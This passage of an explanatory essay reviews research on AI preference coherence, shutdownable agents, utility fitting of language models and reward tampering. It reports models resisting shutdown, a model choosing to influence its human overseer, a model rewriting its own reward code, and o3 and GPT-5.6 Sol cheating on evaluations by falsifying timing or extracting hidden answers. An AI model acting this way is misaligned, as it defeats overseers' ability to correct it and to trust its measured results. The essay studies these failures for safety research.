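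The disagreement is therefore more about whether someone could build a capable AI with particular gaps in its preferences and expect the gaps to last than about whether advanced AI will be goal-directed. Thornley wants to build one because he thinks the right gaps would make an AI accept being switched off.

### Gaps as a way to accept shutdown

Thornley wants gaps because of a theorem he published in 2024, which Thorstad sets out in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or press it itself. Under six conditions, including transitive preferences and backward reasoning, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to stop people from pressing it. If the agent prefers what happens after a press, it will press the button itself.

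Exact indifference would avoid both results, but it is fragile. If an agent is indifferent between shutting down now and running for another hour, one extra coin in that hour gives it a reason to resist shutdown. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two options, it may still have no preference after the coin is added.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have gaps of this kind. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the time until then. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but not between trajectories of different lengths, a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent prefers two coins to one in a short run, but has no preference between either of those and a long run with five coins.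 These must be gaps, by the same reasoning as for the egg and the album, because an agent that was indifferent between the long run and each of the short ones would also be indifferent between one coin and two.

An agent like this might seem likely to toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley's answer is that real choices are between gambles, in which a run could turn out short or long whatever the agent does. He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. An agent following this rule prefers gamble X to gamble Y when

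Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summed over the possible lengths l,

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l. The formula is like expected utility except that it leaves out the probability of each length. Both gambles must give some chance to the same lengths.

For example, suppose that resisting shutdown makes a long run much more likely but uses up one unit of whatever the agent values.

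| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a long run | 10% | 90% |
| Value if the run is short | 10 | 9 |
| Value if the run is long | 100 | 99 |
| Expected utility | 19 | 90 |
| Neutrality+ total | 110 | 108 |

An expected-utility maximizer resists the shutdown, but the agent with Neutrality+ allows it, because that agent acts as if it could not affect how long it will run and considers only what it would lose by resisting.

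This depends on resistance making the agent's work go worse. If blocking the shutdown also improved the work, so that a long run was worth 105, resisting would score 114 and the agent would resist. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, assume that for every way of resisting there is a way of allowing shutdown that is better for some possible run length and no worse for any other. That seems plausible for fighting off an engineer, but less so for copying files to more servers, which could both speed up the work and make the agent harder to switch off.

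The step from POST to Neutrality+ also uses a coherence argument. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that satisfies POST but gives something up to change its chance of a long run to a person who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour. So the proposal needs enough pressure towards consistency to prevent it, but not so much that the agent's preferences become complete.

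Another approach to shutdown gives up the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so that no amount of useful work could make up for disobeying it. Such an agent would obey an instruction it had received, but it would seem to need a further safeguard against influencing whether people give the instruction.

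### Training agents to have gaps

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row without being able to tell which round it is in. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length.

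With two lengths and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1 in the first round. In the second, it is about 0.95 if the agent repeats the first length and 1.05 if it switches. After ten rounds of the same length, an eleventh would earn a multiplier of only 0.59, while switching would earn 1.69. The agent would gain by alternating, but it can't tell which length comes next, so the best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in a run of that length.

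The first experiment used very simple agents on a grid. A game lasted four steps by default, and pressing a button on the grid added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one. The experimenters trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if the agent chooses the two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by the share of available coin value the agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

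| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The method also worked with fairly unequal rewards. When the experimenters stopped dividing by m and varied one coin's value from a tenth to ten times the other's, neutrality stayed above 0.5.

Those agents were trained and tested on the same grid, so the result shows that the reward can produce the pattern but not that the pattern carries over to new situations. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this with neural networks on 200 grids held out of training. With two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, against 0 for ordinary agents. They also collected more of the available value on the new grids, 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64, although the ordinary agents did better on the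 training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In 1,000 new cases, the ordinary version always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST version did this 436 times in the results shown. The other 564 times, it left the button alone and took the best coin available in a short game.

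This is good evidence that training can give a model gaps of a simple kind. The evidence about shutdown is much weaker. Cullen and colleagues gave the models 100 scenarios with two options. Influencing a human overseer reduced oversight but gave a higher expected reward, while keeping the oversight gave a higher reward for any given length of run. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. That is a large drop, but a model that followed Neutrality+ should presumably have refused every time. A rate of 47% is closer to what one would expect from a model that had learned to choose at random whenever the options affected the length of its run. Cullen and colleagues leave a direct test of Neutrality+ to future work.

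Thorstad objects that solutions of this kind impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse, and the measure of usefulness can hide part of that loss. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run one worth 4, a perfectly neutral agent chooses each run half the time and collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 4, yet both get the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They reply that an agent with Neutrality+ wouldn't choose at random in the real world, where it can rarely choose the length of its run outright, and would work much like a maximizer that treated its chances of shutdown as fixed. Nobody has yet shown this in an experiment.

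Whether Thornley's proposal is worth such a tax depends on how strongly AI systems will resist shutdown without it. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen eliminated the resistance. Thorstad concludes that clearer instructions may solve much of the problem in present systems. But Thornley's proposal is meant for systems that have learned unintended goals, and such a system could understand an instruction and still have a reason to ignore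 it.

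## 2023–2026: how coherent trained models are

Omohundro and Thornley disagree about what would become of an AI that starts out with inconsistent or incomplete preferences. A separate question is how consistent a model's preferences are when nobody has trained them to be consistent or incomplete. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure this in language models, using the word "coherent" in two senses. In the sense used so far, a model is coherent if a utility function can represent its preferences. In the other, a model's errors are coherent if it makes the same ones every time it attempts a task.

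A model can be coherent in one sense but not the other. The agent with circular preferences about fruit makes the same swaps every time, but no utility function over the fruit fits its choices. A student whose only goal is the right answer may still make a different mistake on each attempt.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question presented two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. The researchers asked each question ten times, with the outcomes in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program that concentrated on pairs whose ranking was still unclear.

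They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4, and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices left out of the fit, the closer the model is to having a single ranking with some noise.

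Mazeika and colleagues compared models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Property | How they measured it | In more capable models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | average confidence of the choices, over both orders | higher |
| Transitivity | chance that three randomly chosen outcomes form a circle | lower, under 1% in the largest |
| Fit to a utility function | accuracy on choices left out of the fit | higher |
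| Expected utility | gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its prizes | smaller |
| Acting on the utilities | how often a free-form answer names the option with the highest utility | higher, over 60% in the largest |

The result on transitivity is strong. A model choosing at random would produce a circle in 25% of cases, because the three pairs among three outcomes can be decided in eight ways, and two of those are circles. But the test is fairly easy because many of the outcomes differ enormously. A model doesn't need a subtle system of values to prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, and any triple containing the asteroid strike is unlikely to form a circle.

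Some of the lotteries had stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, while for others the model had to work out the odds itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The error shrank for both kinds as models became more capable, which brought them closer to meeting the full von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions than a ranking alone would.

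The measure of completeness is the weakest of the five, because it tracks how decisively a model chooses. A model may choose each option half the time because it is indifferent, which is compatible with completeness, or because it has a preferential gap, which isn't. The measure doesn't test whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice, as it would if the model were indifferent, so greater confidence in larger models doesn't show that they lack the gaps Thornley describes.

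Another of the study's results suggests that larger models may be less consistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. As models grew, a hyperbolic discount curve fitted their answers better and an exponential curve fitted worse. For example, a model with a hyperbolic curve might value a payment t months away at 1/(1 + 0.2t) of its face value. It would prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, which it values at about $682. If both payments were two years further away, it would value them at about $172 and $214, and prefer the $1,500. If it always measures delays from the present, it will plan to wait and then change its mind as the first payment comes due. An exponential discounter never does this. The fitted curves would imply such reversals, but the experimenters didn't test for them.

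### Wording, order and forced choice

Researchers used forced choices between pairs partly because earlier questionnaires had proved unreliable. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models' answers to political and personality tests shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the answers on offer. A choice between two options is simpler, and an experimenter can swap their order to balance out a preference for one position, but the model has to pick one.

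The best-known results of *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) examined this kind of finding by asking for ratings on scales with and without a neutral midpoint. The ratings ranked some countries' lives above others' when the scale had no midpoint, but were more uniform across countries when it had one.

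A mere tie-breaker might seem too weak to explain a rate of ten to one, but the way Mazeika and colleagues calculated the rates can magnify a small preference. They fitted the utility of saving N lives from a country with the curve a × ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same a, the number of lives from one that equals a single life from the other is

exp(difference in b / a).

If the difference in b is 0.23 and a is 1, the rate is about 1.3 to 1. If a is only 0.1, because the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, the same difference gives a rate of 10 to 1. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between countries combined with near-indifference to the number of lives. This is different from valuing one nationality ten times as highly, though it would still be a serious flaw in a system that allocates medical aid.

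The order of the options often affects a model's choices more than the wording does. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that all six models tested chose substantially different options when the options were reordered, while most results didn't change at all when the prompt was paraphrased. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) likewise found that changing the order or labels of the options had a larger effect than reframing the question. Larger models are somewhat less affected by order. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had an order bias, but it was milder than in smaller models, whose choices were too erratic for the statistical model to fit.

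Mazeika and colleagues accept that order effects occur even in leading models. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. They think models express indifference this way when they have to give a letter, much as a person with no preference might always take the option on the left. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted other choices much better.

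This is good evidence that order effects are compatible with having preferences, but weaker evidence that the model is indifferent in those cases. A habit of answering A could hide a weak preference, and a model with a preferential gap would also have to pick a letter somehow. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), for example, a Claude Opus model answered eight questions of taste, such as choosing a name for a café, and scored only 0.03 on a measure of how extreme its averaged choices were. That score could mean that the model was indifferent or that it kept picking whichever option was in a particular position.

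Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across seven prompt languages. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which tested how much money models would accept for inconvenience to a user, found that switching from English almost always raised the amount, in some cases by up to a factor of 100. The two findings are compatible because a correlation across hundreds of outcomes mostly reflects their broad ranking. The price of one good can change a great deal while asteroid strikes stay at the bottom and cures for disease near the top.

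Some tasks give steadier results. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of each prompt and measured the spread of the results relative to their average. The spread was 9.3% for a standard questionnaire about values, but only 2.5% when models decided what to do in a described situation, and under 2% when the experimenters asked them to act on a specified value. The versions differed in wording, which other studies had also found to have fairly little effect.

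Together, the critiques weaken precise claims about what a model values much more than the claim that large models have a rough overall ranking. They also don't refute the finding that coherence increases with capability, since order effects shrink as models grow.

### Budgets, portfolios and several rankings at once

Economists can test a person's consistency by watching what they buy as prices change, rather than asking what they prefer. Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend each week on apples and oranges.

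| Week | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 oranges | $9 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 oranges | $9 |

In week 1 the shopper passes over the second basket though it would have saved $3, which suggests a preference for the first. In week 2 the shopper passes over the first basket though it would have been cheaper, which suggests the opposite preference. Together these choices break a rule called the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. An efficiency index measures how badly they break it, based on how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here they would have to shrink to three-quarters of their size, so the index is 0.75. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

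*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews such tests. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on budgets involving risk, time, other people's welfare and food, higher than people score in comparable experiments. The tests had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so they may have been too easy. In a later experiment, giving models a role such as economist or biotechnology expert made them substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

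GPT-3.5 was a weak model by 2026 standards. If it was already almost perfectly consistent on these budgets, this kind of coherence doesn't require much capability, and more capable models have almost no room to improve on it.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models chose among investment portfolios much as a textbook rational agent would, but often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the labels or positions changed. Strictly speaking, a model that prefers one of two identical portfolios has no coherent preferences over portfolios. Counting the labels as part of the portfolios might make its preferences coherent, but the same trick made Shah's twitching robot a utility maximizer.

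Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea of a single noisy ranking more directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from four lists of 50 items: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, American cities to compare by population, and isotopes to compare by half-life. They used four wordings, both orders and random labels. If a model's choices come from one ranking plus the same kind of noise for every item, they should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time.

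In nearly all cases, the models broke this condition more often than chance would explain. They still did so when the experimenters compared only answers to questions with the same wording and order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

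Chawla and colleagues present this as evidence against the approach in *Utility Engineering*, but the condition is stricter than that study's formula, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose A has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C average 0.5 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.1. The formula then predicts that the model will choose B over C almost always but A over C only 63% of the time, which breaks the condition even though A, B and C have a single ranking. However, the formula cannot produce a circle like the one with the athlete, whatever the averages and variances, because it predicts that the outcome with the higher average will always be chosen more than half the time.

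Their own explanation is that a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and that each answer draws on one of them. Suppose three are equally likely:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The combined choices form a cycle even though no single ranking does, which is the paradox Condorcet found in voting. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. The effective number of rankings varied widely across models and topics. For the runaway car, it was about 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and one for Gemma 4 31B, but for jokes Gemma's was about 3.1. For half-lives, Qwen 2.5 14B's was about 4.5. Questions about half-lives have a right answer, so some of these rankings must reflect confusion about facts rather than rival values.

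This contradicts Mazeika and colleagues less than it appears to. The models had at most 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest in the earlier study, and the items in each list were much more alike, which made circular preferences easier to find. For example, a model can consistently rank disasters below gifts but have no stable preference about which of two strangers to save.

Neither group offered its models a series of trades, so their results don't show how much a trader could take from a model with circular preferences. Circular preferences across separate answers show that a money pump might work, but a model that remembered earlier offers could refuse the last trade.

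### The hot mess hypothesis

The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He argued that people, the most intelligent creatures known, pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He also argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint, which he expected to become harder to meet as a system becomes more complex.

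He tested this by asking scientists he knew for their opinions. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, described partly as how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour. Nobody knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, among organizations and among machines, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

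Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and it has considerable weaknesses. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. They might also have mistaken complicated goals for an absence of goals. He suggested that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but that people understand less of the crow's behavior. Lower coherence also would not necessarily make an intelligent system less effective. If a system's effective ability is its raw ability multiplied by the share it uses coherently, a system with raw ability 100 and a share of 0.3 outperforms one with raw ability 10 and a share of 0.8, by 30 to 8.

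### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements of errors. When a model attempts the same task many times, its average error splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time, and 1 if its results vary but average out to the correct one.

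In programming tasks, the target is code that passes every test. Suppose a task has two tests, and each of two models attempts it many times. A test with pass rate p contributes an error of 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The table averages these over the two tests.

| | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
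| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model | never | half the time | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 17% |
| Stronger model | half the time | always | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 50% |

The stronger model makes a third as many errors as the weaker one and is no more variable, yet its error-incoherence is three times as high. In this pass-or-fail setting, error-incoherence is the chance that the model would pass a test on another attempt after just failing it.

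Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench) and questions about an AI's attitude to matters such as being switched off. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. On one question about disconnection, which they chose because it was among the most variable, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

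Their clearest finding is that errors were more random on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. To control for difficulty, since harder questions take longer, the experimenters also split the answers to each question at the median length. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence, though accuracy was about the same in both halves. Larger reasoning budgets, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it further, because averaging E answers divides the variance by E. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

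The results on size are more mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more systematic, while their errors on the hardest became more random, though that trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Llama 3 models did not on the hardest questions. The experimenters also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended closer to the minimum, but their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (random error), which suggests that they learned the target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

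Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects to the measure behind this conclusion. Under that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent, even though it hardly ever errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

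The objection is sound against the general conclusion. In its summary of the study, Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, describes incoherence as behaviour that serves no consistent objective. A high error-incoherence score can't establish that, because a chess player who always wants to win but loses through a different blunder each time would also score close to 1. The measure is more useful to engineers, who can fix random failures by averaging or retrying but need a different remedy for systematic ones.

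The tasks also have known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for them matched what people wanted. They warn that bias from a badly specified objective could dominate as models improve. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that a capable model with a badly chosen goal would pursue it erratically. It also does not contradict *Utility Engineering*, because larger models could rank outcomes more consistently while a growing share of their remaining mistakes on hard problems is random.

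### Being coherent and seeking coherence

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, which is close to Omohundro's rationality drive. He suggested that people should worry if intelligence and coherence started to rise together. By the measures in *Utility Engineering* they already do, at least where coherence means having consistent preferences. But each point on the paper's graphs is a separate model that a company trained and released, so the trend can't show that any model noticed an inconsistency and removed it.

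Ordinary training is a simpler explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another more closely, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If each model had instead repaired its own circular preferences, we would have less reason to expect them to agree, because an agent can break a circle by dropping any preference in it. People can also impose consistency on purpose. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained a forecasting model on artificial choices that obey GARP, and its predictions of what consumers would buy improved substantially. These cases fit one of the three kinds of pressure that Grace distinguished, in which an agent's makers make it more coherent.

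*Utility Engineering* includes one result on how models regard changes to their own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to reversing their strongest preferences. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that an AI will protect its utility function. The aversion could also work against the rationality drive, since removing circular preferences means reversing one of them. But the models only compared descriptions, and the researchers say the results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

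To test for the drive toward coherence in a language model, experimenters could give it an inconsistency that hinders its goals and let it edit its standing instructions or choose its successor's training data, without asking it to become more consistent. If it removed that inconsistency and left a harmless one alone, that would be evidence for Omohundro's prediction, which covers only repairs whose benefits outweigh the effort. Mazeika, Chawla, Hägele and their colleagues all tested finished models that had no way to change themselves or train a successor, so their experiments could not have detected the drive.

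## 2022–2026: reward tampering by trained models

The counterfeit-utility drive is easier to look for in present systems than the rationality drive, because a language model often has a chance to fake its score. Whether it takes that chance should depend on its goal. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner had reward as its goal by definition, and Cohen and colleagues argued that an advanced agent would probably acquire that goal. Turner (2022), who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward shapes what a system learns but need not become its goal.

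### What reward does to a learner

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The learning algorithm responds to the button by making the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations. While the robot is tidying, its network is probably processing the trash, the can and its own arm, so the algorithm strengthens habits of noticing trash, grabbing it and putting it away. The robot doesn't need to think about the button. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes it sound like something the robot must enjoy.

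He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Omohundro's chess robot that raises its counter fits this definition, unlike his robot whose goal is to win games.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Some theorems show that a learner that tries everything will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, even if this means crossing the world to take an extremely rewarding drug. But a real system that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

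If the robot has already learned to care about trash when it finds out what the button does, it will leave the button alone. Pressing it would lead the algorithm to strengthen the robot's habit of pressing buttons, and the robot would put away less trash in future. Turner expects most other goals to give the same result. His argument is nearly the same as Omohundro's about the win counter, except that he expects training to produce goals about the world, while Omohundro told designers to write them into a utility function.

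A robot that hits the button by accident early in training has no goal to protect yet, and the algorithm will make it more likely to hit the button again. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the consequences. He also expects trained systems to have some weaker desires for reward, as many people do. In a footnote, he imagines offering someone either pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza, and guesses that most people would take the pleasure. This guess is in tension with his use of people as an example of learners who mostly don't wirehead.

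### When training would favour wanting reward

In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system which chooses whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to get more reward than one that tries to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking system over time. Suppose a model trains on 100 programming problems, five of which have faulty tests that reject every correct solution. A model that writes a correct solution to every problem passes 95, while one that writes whatever the tests accept can pass all 100.

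Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that a system may come to want the task before it has met many such cases. If it is clever enough by then, it might avoid experiences that would change its goals. Byrnes still would have weakened Turner's claim that agents won't try to maximize reward to say only that they won't necessarily do so. Christiano thought that even Byrnes's scenario required reward and task completion to agree perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden argued that they might not, because a model that learns from human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the rater will like best.

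Finnveden's point seems strong because it doesn't depend on the model ever finding a way to control its reward. Small errors by graders are common in training, while opportunities to take over the grading are rare. A model therefore has many more chances to learn to study its grader than to learn to tamper. A model that learned to want high grades might still tamper when it got the opportunity.

In another reply, Chris van Merwijk said he thought that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper he had co-written, already contained the basic idea. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum, cites the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the world to plan with. A system such as AIXI, which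 predicts the reward from each plan and carries out the best one, pursues reward because its designers built it to.

The robot starts out knowing nothing about reward, so early training can't strengthen any thoughts about it. But a language model starts reinforcement learning having already read about reward, graders and AI systems that cheat. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case. He has since accepted that this prior knowledge makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

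*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats these positions as competing guesses about what training strengthens. It defines motivations by their effects, so a reward-seeking motivation is one that pushes the system towards actions the system believes will lead to high reward. Motivations that earn reward in training gain influence over how the released system behaves. Wanting reward is a good candidate for such a motivation because it is a simple goal and leads to rewarded actions without a chain of reasoning about why they are useful. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the same considerations favour related goals, such as wanting to be influential after release.

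These motives can be hard to tell apart. The following table extends the programming example with a score that the model can edit without affecting training or release.

| What the model wants | Sound tests | Faulty tests | Score it can edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct code | solves the problem | solves the problem and fails | leaves it alone |
| A high score | solves the problem | gives the tests what they accept | edits it |
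| Influence after release | solves the problem | gives the tests what they accept | leaves it alone |

All three models behave identically when the tests are sound. Making the score editable doesn't distinguish the first from the third, so a model that declines to tamper may still not care about the task. The later post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results after release, depending on the motive. It also says the behavioral selection model leaves out an important process, the way reflection changes a system's motives. Omohundro's prediction depends on reflection, so a theory of what training selects can't determine whether a system with mixed motives would reject counterfeit utility after reflecting on it.

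### From flattery to rewriting the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether mild gaming of a reward can lead to tampering with it. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, beginning with flattering a user's political views. They then gave it a task with access to the code that computed its reward, which they had not trained it to change. The model rewrote the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials.

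In the few positive cases, the model tampered with its reward. This comes close to wireheading because the model set its own score instead of earning it. Omohundro predicted that AI would refuse counterfeit utility, but here the model produced it. The experiment also shows that training a model to flatter can, though rarely, lead it to cheat in much more serious ways.

The other trials fit Turner's view that training with reward seldom produces a reward optimizer, since such a model should have changed the code far more often. But they are weak evidence for the counterfeit-utility drive, because a model might leave the code alone for reasons other than protecting the score. It might not notice the opportunity, or editing the file might have nothing to do with the user's request.

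### Cheating that changes the measurements

By 2025 the leading models were cheating without any such preparation. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed probably because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. Sometimes o3 found the reference answer and returned it, which is reward hacking. Other times it changed the code that timed its program, which is tampering because it made the measurement itself false. When METR asked o3 whether users would want this kind of behaviour, it answered no, so the cheating was not just the result of misunderstanding the request.

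A year later, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements, the time horizon, almost meaningless. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete in half of its attempts. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had for any other public model in the same test set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The measured time horizon depends on how one treats the attempts that involved cheating.

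| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it isn't a fair compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also warned that how often a model cheats can depend partly on the wording of the task and the prompts around it.

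In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its trial submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both are reward hacking rather than reward tampering, because the scoring still worked as designed.

METR's score may not be the measure of success that Omohundro expected a system to protect, but the cheating is still some evidence about the model's goals. If GPT-5.6 Sol's main goal had been to solve the problems, it would have had little use for a copied answer. In these runs, METR guarded against counterfeits, while the model behaved more like the chess robot whose goal is a high number in its counter.

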